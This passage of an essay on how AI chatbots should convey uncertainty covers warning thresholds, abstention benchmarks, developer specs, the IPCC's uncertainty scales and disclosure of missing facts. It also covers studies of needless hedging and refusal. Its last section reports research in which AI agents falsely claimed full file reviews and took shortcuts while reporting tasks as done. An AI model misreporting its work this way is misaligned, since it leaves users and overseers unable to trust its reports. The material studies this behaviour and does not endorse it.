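Never warning is worth 3,500 less than the best policy, and always warning is worth 2,700 less. The second figure is generous to always warning because it assumes that people will check 1,000 answers in a row, even after finding that nearly all of them were right. If they stop checking, always warning is worth 4,200, the same as never warning. The 100 doubtful answers carry the same warning as the other 900, so users can't tell which ones most need checking. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same defect, since it applies to every answer and doesn't help the user judge a particular one.

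Declining every question is the worst policy in the table, even though it prevents all wrong answers. In this example, it denies a good answer to more people than it protects from a wrong one.

Unnecessary hedging also misstates the model's confidence. When scored for faithful expression, a sentence that understates that confidence does as badly as one that overstates it by the same amount. Even the IPCC lets its authors state some findings as facts.

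An AI system can be overcautious because its confidence was measured inaccurately. Averaging over five samples apparently made the estimates of GPT-5-mini's confidence too low on the CoQA questions, so a developer who added a warning to every answer below 95% would probably have put warnings on many answers that didn't need them.

### What models do when a wrong answer costs points

At least one benchmark already penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions about law, health, software and other professional subjects. The models could not search and were prompted to answer only if confident, since abstaining was better than being wrong. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a right answer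 raises it, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

At the launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have come fourth. The share of wrong answers in the next table follows from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues report, except for Claude 4.1 Opus, where it follows from the score:

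| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy of all 36 models, so an ordinary benchmark would have ranked them first. But GPT-5 dropped below Haiku, which was less than half as accurate, because GPT-5 answered nearly everything. Three of the four people who wrote the paper on guessing, including Kalai, worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, so the company evidently understood the problem but had not fully solved it.

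Haiku's caution deserves less praise than it seems to, because it still answered too many questions that it got wrong. It declined or partly answered most questions, but only 42% of its remaining answers were right. A model that reliably answered only when it was more than 50% likely to be right would have been right more than half the time.

The ranking also depends on the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues warn. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, the same answers would put Haiku at about −50, ahead of Opus at −58, Grok 4 at −78 and GPT-5 at −109. These scores aren't quite a fair forecast, because the models might have declined more often if they had been told about the harsher penalty.

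These models are a year old and developers have since replaced them, so the scores don't describe current chatbots. Jackson and colleagues also used frontier models' results to make sure the questions were hard, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5 got half of its users' questions wrong. The gap between accuracy and self-restraint is more likely to carry over to current models. In April 2026, Zong, Li and colleagues still described current models in *I-CALM* as often failing to abstain on factual questions with checkable answers. They tried to fix this with the prompt alone, by stating the rewards for answering and abstaining, much as Kalai and colleagues propose, and adding principles about humility.

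Every question in *AA-Omniscience* has an answer, though the model may not know it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that have no good answer as asked. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some leave out a necessary fact. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. To make more such questions, the researchers deleted the information before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

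AbstentionBench defines abstention broadly, to include pointing out a missing fact, adding a caveat or answering only in part. Even so, the models tested did poorly on most of its datasets. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally lowered abstention further. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one family of models after each stage of training and found that the stage that rewarded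 verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. We would expect this from Kalai and colleagues' argument, because that kind of training uses right-or-wrong grades directly as the reward.

These results call for caution because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, among them GPT-4o and o1, and a small language model did the grading, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time on a sample. But the failure persists in the 2026 models that Afrasyab tested on shortened health questions, which often did not indicate that anything was missing.

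*AbstentionBench* also includes questions that models should answer, so it can detect needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models abstained, they were usually right to, so they concentrated on missed abstentions. This finding and the launch results of *AA-Omniscience* suggest that answering too readily was by far the bigger problem in 2025. That may not last, because a developer who trains hard against wrong answers can make a model decline too often. Haiku shows that a model can decline a lot and still get most of its answers wrong.

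The problem may be fixable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models show internal signs that a problem can't be solved, but fail to abstain. If so, developers only need to get models to act on their existing ability to spot such questions. A careful instruction in the prompt also increased abstention in *AbstentionBench*, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompts can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty.

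### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and they use these documents in training. The documents set out the companies' aims, and the models may behave differently. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* said that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it.

That version treated uncertainty partly as a safety matter. It gave wrong medication doses as an example of a mistake in carrying out a task, and its suggested ways to limit the damage included expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

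The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026 and makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is also a reason to tell them about doubts. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

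Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January. An outside summary with the same title describes the honesty the document asks for as truthful, calibrated and free of "epistemic cowardice", which roughly means being vague to avoid taking a position. The summary also quotes Anthropic as saying that excessive caution is just as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. The arithmetic with 1,000 questions led to a similar conclusion, that too many warnings are nearly as bad as too few.

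The two companies differ in emphasis on where to set the threshold. The passage on medication doses in OpenAI's older Spec focuses on the harm from a wrong answer, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Anthropic's remark on caution focuses on the downside of holding back, which is a reason to keep the threshold well short of 100%. But OpenAI's older Spec also put helpfulness first among its general principles, and Anthropic's demand for calibration rules out confident guessing as firmly as it rules out needless hedging.

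None of these principles sets a threshold for adding a warning. Being truthful about uncertainty, or calibrated, determines how sure a model should sound if it raises the matter, but not whether a 93% chance of being right about a drug interaction is enough to leave the warning out. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about the new Spec as a whole. He finds it similar in practice to the old one and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For warnings, the difficult cases are the ones near the threshold.

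Outsiders can't check whether a model has used good judgment unless someone has said what good judgment would be. A company could publish thresholds for a few broad kinds of question, say 95% for drug interactions and 60% for film trivia, and testers could then check whether the model's plain answers in each group were right at least that often. There is still a good argument for leaving the decision to judgment, since no company could write down a number for every case. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the likely real-world harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. App developers are better placed to set thresholds because they know their users. Someone building a pharmacy assistant knows roughly how much harm a wrong answer would do and how quickly a pharmacist could check it, and can work out a threshold from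 that.

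## Reporting the strength of the evidence separately from the probability

Using a threshold to decide when to answer plainly requires a probability, and a language model can produce one for any question, even one nobody has studied. A user who reads "50%" can't tell whether the number is based on decades of research or on nothing.

A coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next one. An untested drug also has a 50% chance of helping a patient if every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. If the coin then lands heads in eight of the next ten tosses, a standard formula for updating such estimates, (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 509 ÷ 1,012, or 50.3%. If the drug helps eight of its first ten patients, the same formula raises the chance that it helps the next patient to 9 ÷ 12, or 75%.

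The difference matters even more for groups. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads falls between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. If doctors give the untested drug to 100 patients, every total from 0 to 100 successes is equally probable, so the chance of a total between 40 and 60 is only about 21%. A patient who can wait may benefit from waiting for a trial of the drug, whereas more tosses of a fair coin would not change the odds.

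### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC reports the strength of the evidence and the probability on separate scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains both scales in four pages.

For the confidence scale, authors first assess the type of evidence (such as experiments, theory, computer models or expert judgment), its amount, its quality and its consistency, and rate the evidence overall as "limited", "medium" or "robust". Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality research support the same conclusion. The authors then rate agreement, meaning how far scientists in the field accept the same explanation, as "low", "medium" or "high". Agreement can be low even when results are consistent, for example when five studies find the same thing but are all too weak to persuade scientists.

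Each team uses its ratings of evidence and agreement to choose a confidence level: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Stronger evidence and wider agreement go with higher confidence, but there is no formula, and two teams may reasonably assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, a team should report only the two ratings, without a confidence level. It should present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why it is presenting them.

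The IPCC's confidence levels used to be probabilities, but they no longer are. Its 2005 guidance equated "very high confidence" with at least a 9 in 10 chance of being right, and "high confidence" with about an 8 in 10 chance. In 2010, an independent review recommended against using the scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the AR5 guidance note keeps the terms but no longer defines them with numbers.

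Probabilities belong to the likelihood scale, which has seven terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely", and their edges are deliberately fuzzy. Authors who can give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, should use it instead of a term. This also avoids confusing lay readers, who often interpret the terms differently.

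IPCC authors should normally state a probability only if their confidence in the finding is high or very high, and they then don't have to mention the confidence level. Readers can therefore assume the evidence is good when an IPCC report gives a probability alone, but they can't assume this when a chatbot does the same.

### How precise a statement can be

Six criteria, labeled A to F, tie the precision of a statement to how much the authors know. The last column of this table applies them to imaginary drugs:

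| | What the authors know | What they should report | What a chatbot could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or the process is poorly understood or hard to measure | Ratings of evidence and agreement only, with the evidence for each direction | "Two small studies disagree about whether it raises or lowers blood pressure." |
| B | The direction of an effect, but not its size | A confidence level if possible, and whether an opposite effect is plausible | "Good evidence shows that it raises blood pressure, but not by how much." |
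| C | The rough size, to within a factor of ten or so | A confidence level if possible, and the assumptions | "At normal doses, the harm seems to affect about one user in 1,000, rather than one in 100." |
| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level, and what determines the limits | "It likely lowers blood pressure by 2 to 6 points. The trials left out people over 80." |
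| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | The probability, the assumptions and the chances of other outcomes, including extreme ones | "About 3% of users get a rash, and about one in 10,000 gets a dangerous one." |
| F | A full probability distribution | A graph or a set of percentiles, including the extremes | "Half of patients recover within 5 days, 90% within 9 and 99% within 16." |

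The untested drug falls under A, so the guidance rules out describing its chances as "50%", but no such rule stops a language model from giving that figure.

Even a well-founded range can be too narrow. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding how something works. The margin of error in a drug trial, for example, covers chance differences between patients but not the possibility that the trial measured the wrong thing. A chatbot that repeats the margin without that qualification makes the result look firmer than it is.

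### Rules that a chatbot could adopt

Authors following the guidance must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. The phrase is for outcomes that the evidence puts between 33% and 66%, such as a coin toss. The "Equal Chances" label on American seasonal forecasts confused the two cases. A chatbot that finds no studies of a drug should say so, because "it may or may not work" could also describe a drug that works for half of patients.

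The guidance also requires a "traceable account" of every key finding, which describes the evidence and agreement behind it, including the assumptions and how the authors reconciled conflicting results. For a chatbot, this could be one or two sentences on how many studies exist, how large they were and where they disagree, with links. If the answer about ibuprofen and kidneys had mentioned that the trial had 25 patients and lasted seven days, a reader could have given it less weight even without a label. I expect this rule to help users most, because they or their pharmacist can check the account even if the model is a poor judge of evidence.

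The guidance recommends rating a conditional finding separately from its condition. Suppose that one in ten people who ask about a drug combination has weak kidneys, and that the combination harms 90% of them and nobody else. The overall risk is 9%, which counts as "very unlikely" on the likelihood scale. With separate ratings, harm is very likely for people with weak kidneys, and weak kidneys are uncommon among those who ask. Users who see only the overall rating won't learn that they need to find out whether they have weak kidneys.

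Improbable outcomes are worth mentioning if they would be serious. In the Japanese NSAID study, about 1 in 780 people developed acute kidney injury. That is 0.13%, so the IPCC's term would be "exceptionally unlikely". An answer that said only that would be correct but could leave out the warning signs those few people need to know. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report such outcomes, especially if they would be large, lasting, widespread or irreversible. Climate scientists had learned this from experience. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's language, reports that the Fourth Assessment noted the possibility of rapid ice-sheet flow but did not assess it. Such possibilities matter because a levee built for the middle projection of sea-level rise may be far too low for the highest one.

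When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier. People can disagree about which findings meet that standard. When governments reviewed the summary of the IPCC's physical science report in 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on warming, and a co-chair replied that this was a statement of fact. Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean. A chatbot doesn't need governments to approve its wording, so it can say without a qualifier that smoking causes lung cancer.

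People react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so the guidance also advises authors to consider giving both figures.

### An answer based on three small trials

Suppose a user asks whether an imaginary herbal extract helps people fall asleep. Three trials have tested it, with 24, 31 and 40 adults. In two of them, people who took the extract fell asleep 10 to 15 minutes sooner, but the manufacturer paid for both. In the third, they took slightly longer. No trial lasted more than four weeks, and sleep researchers disagree about whether the extract does anything beyond a placebo effect. However, there is overwhelming evidence that the extract makes prescription sleeping pills dangerously strong.

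The trials are few, small, short and inconsistent, so the evidence on falling asleep is limited. Agreement is low, and the effect could go in either direction, which puts the question under criterion A. The answer should therefore give no probability and no confidence level, but describe the evidence on each side:

> Nobody knows yet whether this extract helps people fall asleep. Three small trials have tested it, on 95 adults in total. In two, people fell asleep 10 to 15 minutes sooner, but the manufacturer paid for both. In the third, they took slightly longer. No trial lasted more than four weeks, so the effects of longer use are unknown. The extract makes prescription sleeping pills dangerously strong, so it is not safe to take them together.

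The last sentence has no hedge because the evidence for it is overwhelming, and it starts with the condition because the danger applies only to some users. The answer uses none of the IPCC's terms, because a user can understand that three small trials disagree without knowing that "limited evidence, low agreement" is a technical rating.

"Research suggests it may help" would be a worse answer, since it fits the two favorable trials and leaves out everything else. "Studies conflict, so it probably doesn't work" would also be wrong. If the extract works, and each small trial has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, all three will detect it about 6% of the time, none will about 22% of the time, and the results will be mixed the other 72% of the time. We should expect small trials to conflict for many treatments that work, and for some that don't.

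If a large independent trial measured the effect well, the question would move to criterion D or E, and the chatbot could then give a range or a probability.

### How experts use the scales

Even IPCC authors disagree about what the scales mean. Janzwood interviewed 14 IPCC authors and officials for *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020). Most saw a likelihood term as the output of a particular model or statistical study, which the report's authors then had to judge. But one said that "very confident" and "very likely" express similar levels of trust in a finding. "Very likely" can therefore mean that a climate model produced the result in more than 90% of its runs, or that the authors themselves are more than 90% sure of it, and readers usually can't tell which.

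Weak findings also tend to be left out of what most readers see. Ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters, but they made up at most 1.5% of the uncertainty terms in the reports' summaries for policymakers. Statements of low certainty nearly disappeared from the summaries too. One author explained that governments can reasonably ask why a summary includes things that scientists have little confidence in. That makes sense when authors are choosing a few dozen findings from a long report. But a chatbot's user has asked about one thing, and needs to be told if nobody knows the answer.

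Some teams wrote their text first and added the uncertainty terms later, often under time pressure. Janzwood recommends against this, because judging the evidence is supposed to be the main work of an assessment. A chatbot that writes a confident answer and then adds an uncertainty label would have the same problem.

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC experts in 2018 for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022). Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the IPCC's guidance on these terms always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the size of the gap is uncertain. One respondent asked how likely it was that mainstream economics is right about things. This is a fair objection, because some disagreements are about how to look at a question, and no probability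 or confidence level describes them well.

In the survey, Kause and colleagues also tested whether experts applied the scales as written. When the evidence was weak and agreement was low, 88% still chose a confidence level, although the guidance says to give none. The experts were also asked what probability ranges they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely". When "likely" came with high confidence, 50% of the ranges fell within the official band of 66–100%, compared with 18% when it came with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the figure fell from 42% to 20%. The ranges became wider with medium confidence, and their limits moved toward 50%.

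The experts evidently let the strength of the evidence change how they read the probability. This is partly sensible, since anyone who distrusts the study behind a 75% estimate has reason to discount the estimate. But it means that even specialists don't treat side-by-side labels for probability and strength of evidence as independent pieces of information. A sentence such as "one small trial suggests about 75%" may be safer, because readers can see what they are discounting and why.

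Researchers have proposed several improvements. Janzwood suggests that each team write down its rules for turning ratings into confidence levels before it starts, and that authors identify the study each likelihood comes from. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, object that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment rather than a process others could repeat. They want authors to base the statements on systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question by a fixed method. Their group includes Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance. *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports* recommends borrowing from GRADE, the system medical panels use to rate evidence.

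The IPCC does not seem to have adopted any of this for its Seventh Assessment, which is now under way. The Fifth and Sixth Assessments both used the 2010 guidance. In its plans for the Seventh, the IPCC (2025) lists 12 topics that concern all the working groups, and uncertainty language is not among them. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025) describe months of training for new authors without mentioning revised uncertainty guidance.

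### Whether a model can rate evidence

To rate evidence as an IPCC team does, a model would need information about which studies exist, how good they are, whether they are independent and whether specialists accept them. Its training text is a poor guide to these things. A thousand web pages may repeat the result of a single trial, while a careful study that found no effect may appear once, or only behind a paywall. Repeated sampling doesn't help either, because getting the same answer ten times doesn't show that ten studies support it.

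A model can easily learn to use confidence terms without learning to judge the evidence behind them. The phrase "high confidence" appears throughout the IPCC's reports, so a model can learn which kinds of sentences it tends to follow. *ClimateX* (2023) tested this by taking sentences from the Sixth Assessment, hiding their confidence levels and asking models to supply them. GPT-3.5 got 39.7% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four levels.

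Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models, which developers have since replaced:

| Who or what supplied the confidence level | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on labeled IPCC sentences | 53.7% |
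| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

RoBERTa, a tiny model by current standards, beat every larger model that lacked search. It presumably learned which wording goes with which level rather than how to weigh climate research. The larger models may have relied on similar cues, so even a much better score on this test would not prove that a model can judge evidence.

The jump to 89.3% with search doesn't show that the model could have rated the evidence without the expert panel. The sentences come from public reports that print the panel's confidence level right after each one, so a search could have found the answer. It is fine for a chatbot to look up an expert panel's rating, as long as it says whose rating it is.

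On average, nearly all the models erred in the dangerous direction by overestimating confidence, especially for findings that the IPCC had rated low or medium. This may be partly because the IPCC's widely read summaries contain almost no weak findings, although nobody has tested that. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, its accuracy levelled off after a modest amount of reasoning and then fell, and it became more overconfident.

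Giving a model the studies should help, but it may not be enough. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and Sun, 2025) tested 24 models on the same studies that medical experts had used in their reviews. The models were overconfident, and unlike the experts, none was properly skeptical of low-quality findings. Performance tended to fall as the text got longer. Larger models were not consistently better, and extra training on medical knowledge reduced accuracy.

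More recently, Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, compiled 20,611 clinical claims with evidence grades on a four-level scale and asked 22 models that anyone can download to grade each claim. The grades the models stated were no better than chance. Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple program to predict the grade from each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. This worked moderately well, with a median AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance.

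The signal came largely from the words in the claims, and it didn't carry over to other topics or grading systems. That looks more like RoBERTa's skill with wording than like knowledge about the strength of the evidence that the models had but didn't report. The signal identified weakly supported claims with an AUROC of 0.69, so it could still be useful for choosing which claims a person should check.

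The test was also harder than it sounds. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and each grade depended on how the trial's automatic risk-of-bias score compared with those of the other trials. A one-sentence summary seldom reveals how well a trial was run, so human experts might have done badly too. The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Still, a chatbot that answers from memory often has only a remembered claim too, without access to the study behind it.

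A chatbot should probably not grade the strength of the evidence by itself, even if it can read the studies. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise each author to write down a judgment before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Developers can do something similar by having several models grade the same studies separately before comparing the results. But the models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

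For now, a developer has good reason not to let the model assign its own evidence labels. If an expert panel has rated a finding, the model can look up the rating and name the panel. If not, it can describe the studies it retrieved and link to them, so that users can catch any it invented or misread. "Three trials, 95 adults, mixed results" is useful to a reader even if the model can't tell whether that counts as limited or medium evidence.

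## Saying what is missing, out of date or out of scope

Even a good description of the evidence doesn't help a user whose answer depends on a blood test the chatbot has never seen, or on a tax rate that changed last month. The system then needs to point out the gap, and the most useful way to sort such gaps is by what the user can do about them. The details in this table are invented, apart from the drug interaction and the prescription charges:

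| What is missing | What the user can do | Bad disclosure | Good disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the user | Supply it | "Consult a doctor before taking any medicine." | "I don't know how well your kidneys work. If they are weak, ibuprofen with lisinopril could damage them. A pharmacist can check your last blood test." |
| Events after the training data ends | Look them up | "My information may be outdated." | "My figure for this tax rate dates from January 2026. If a later budget changed it, your bill will be different. The tax office's website has the current rate." |
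| The place whose rules apply | Name it | "Rules may vary by location." | "England charges many adults for prescriptions, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland don't. Tell me where you live and I can say which rule applies." |
| A source the system could not open | Open it or paste it in | "From the documents provided, the contract looks standard." | "I couldn't open the fee schedule. An exit fee could make this the more expensive contract. Paste the text here and I'll compare them." |
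| A check the system did not run | Run it | "The payment page should work now." | "I couldn't test a real payment, because that needs your bank's test account. If the new code is wrong, customers could pay twice. Make one test payment before you publish it." |
| An answer nobody has | Decide without it | "More research is needed." | "No study of this supplement has lasted more than a year, so nobody knows whether ten years of it is safe. If that worries you, the cautious choice is to stop after a year." |

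Most of the bad disclosures are true but, like a standing notice, would fit almost any answer on the same subject.

### The three parts

A good disclosure covers what the system doesn't know, how that would change the answer, and how to find out. The second part is the most important for chatbots to keep, because it lets people ignore the gap if it doesn't affect them. Someone with a recent normal kidney test can read the first example and move on, whereas "consult a doctor" gives everyone the same advice, which probably nobody will follow.

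The second part also shows which gaps to leave out. A chatbot asked about ibuprofen doesn't know the user's job or shoe size either, but no plausible answer would change its advice. If several missing facts would change the advice, the chatbot should start with one that is fairly likely to apply to this user and could cause serious harm if it does.

When nobody has the answer, the third part has to be advice on how to decide without it. Users may rarely get this kind of disclosure. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, writes that AI almost never answers a health question with "we don't know". This is a commentator's observation, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the test results on abstention.

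### When a question is better than a caveat

If the user has the missing fact, the chatbot can ask for it before answering. It can also answer immediately and add a caveat, such as "unless you have kidney disease". Asking delays the answer for every user. A caveat adds almost no delay, but it doesn't help users who overlook it.

Suppose again that a drug combination is harmful for 5% of the people who ask about it, that a right answer is worth 10, and that acting on a wrong one is worth −90. Telling everyone that the combination is safe is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average. If the chatbot asks about kidney disease first, everyone gets the right answer, but replying takes time and trouble worth 1, so the value is 9. If the chatbot gives a caveat instead, and a share m of the people at risk overlook it, each of them loses 100 compared with the right answer, so the average value is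 10 − 0.05 × m × 100 = 10 − 5m. Asking is better if more than 20% of the people at risk would overlook the caveat.

In general, asking is better when

s × m × (V + L) > q

where s is the share of users for whom the missing fact changes the answer, V is the value of a right answer, L is the cost of a wrong one and q is the cost of replying. If the fact changes the answer for half of users instead of 5%, asking is better as soon as 2% of them would overlook the caveat. If a wrong answer costs only 10, and the fact matters to 5% of users, asking is never better. Some users will also leave rather than reply. If one in ten do, and leaving is worth 0, the value of asking drops to 8.1, and the caveat is better unless more than 38% of the people at risk would overlook it.

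Asking users for a missing fact helps only if they know it. Many people don't know how well their kidneys work, so they would guess, and a caveat that tells them how to find out is safer. But caveats become unreadable when several facts are missing, because three yes-or-no facts already produce eight cases. A system about to spend an hour on a task should ask at the start, since a caveat at the end comes after the system has done the wrong work.

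*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, on 48 tasks whose instructions had been made ambiguous or incomplete. How often the agents asked for clarification varied more with the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, than with the model. Developers can therefore change how often a product asks without training a new model.

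Benchmarks may be part of the cause. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) estimates that between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in several widely used datasets are ambiguous without more context. The question in the title, for instance, doesn't identify the championship or the year. Models did significantly worse on such questions, and better once the researchers rewrote them to be specific. They kept the expected answers fixed, so the improvement is an upper limit on what clarification could achieve. A benchmark that accepts only one answer to an ambiguous question gives no credit for asking what the question means, just as most benchmarks give none for "I don't know".

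### Old rules and local rules

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of how chatbots handle changing and local rules. Every day for ten weeks, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots (five, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*). They annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They checked, among other things, whether a chatbot acknowledged its limitations and whether it recognized that its knowledge might be out of date.

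Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Where rules differ among the UK's four nations, several chatbots gave one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. Either error could cause someone to lose money or an entitlement. A short clause giving the date or naming the nation would have prevented much of the harm.

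Twenty-two questions are enough to prove that these failures happen, and repeating them daily can reveal answers that change from one day to the next. The questions can't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because Full Fact chose them instead of randomly sampling what people ask. Even with a random sample, a chatbot that failed on one question in ten would get through all 22 without a failure about 10% of the time. Asking 22 questions on 70 days produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, but that mostly makes the results for those 22 more precise. The set is also too small to rank the chatbots, since each question moves a chatbot's score by about 4.5 percentage points.

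Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond Full Fact's questions. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested models with more than 22,000 prompts about public services. The quality of the answers varied enormously, and the models rarely admitted to not knowing, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The consumer group Which? found two AI tools quoting capital gains tax rates that had ended in October 2024, while ChatGPT referred people to a pensions service that no longer exists. In another test by Which?, ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. It is mandatory only for travelers who need a visa, and Which? says UK residents don't need one.

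### Work that an agent did not do

Omissions can be harder for users to catch than errors such as a wrong tax rate, which they can check by looking up the correct one. Someone who has handed an agent a long task often sees only its final report, and may have no reason to suspect that it skipped a step.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often such reports hide unfinished work. They gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped the review. Each set was small enough for the models to process at once. A program then checked each agent's log and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. By that lenient standard, 68% of the 1,140 reviews still left at least one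 file unopened.

This table shows what the agents reported after those incomplete reviews, for six of the models and for all 12 together:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
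| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to look. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to open more files but didn't make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest.

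These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. There were only five tasks, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately made them demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. Agents looked better on shorter tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on small coding jobs, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. For most combinations, none of the 12 runs ended with the agent taking the shortcut and reporting the job as done, but an agent that did so 10% of the time would still have a 28% chance of that result. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents on short tasks, confirmed 13 over-claims. The two agents whose logs were readable in detail always ran the tests before their final message.

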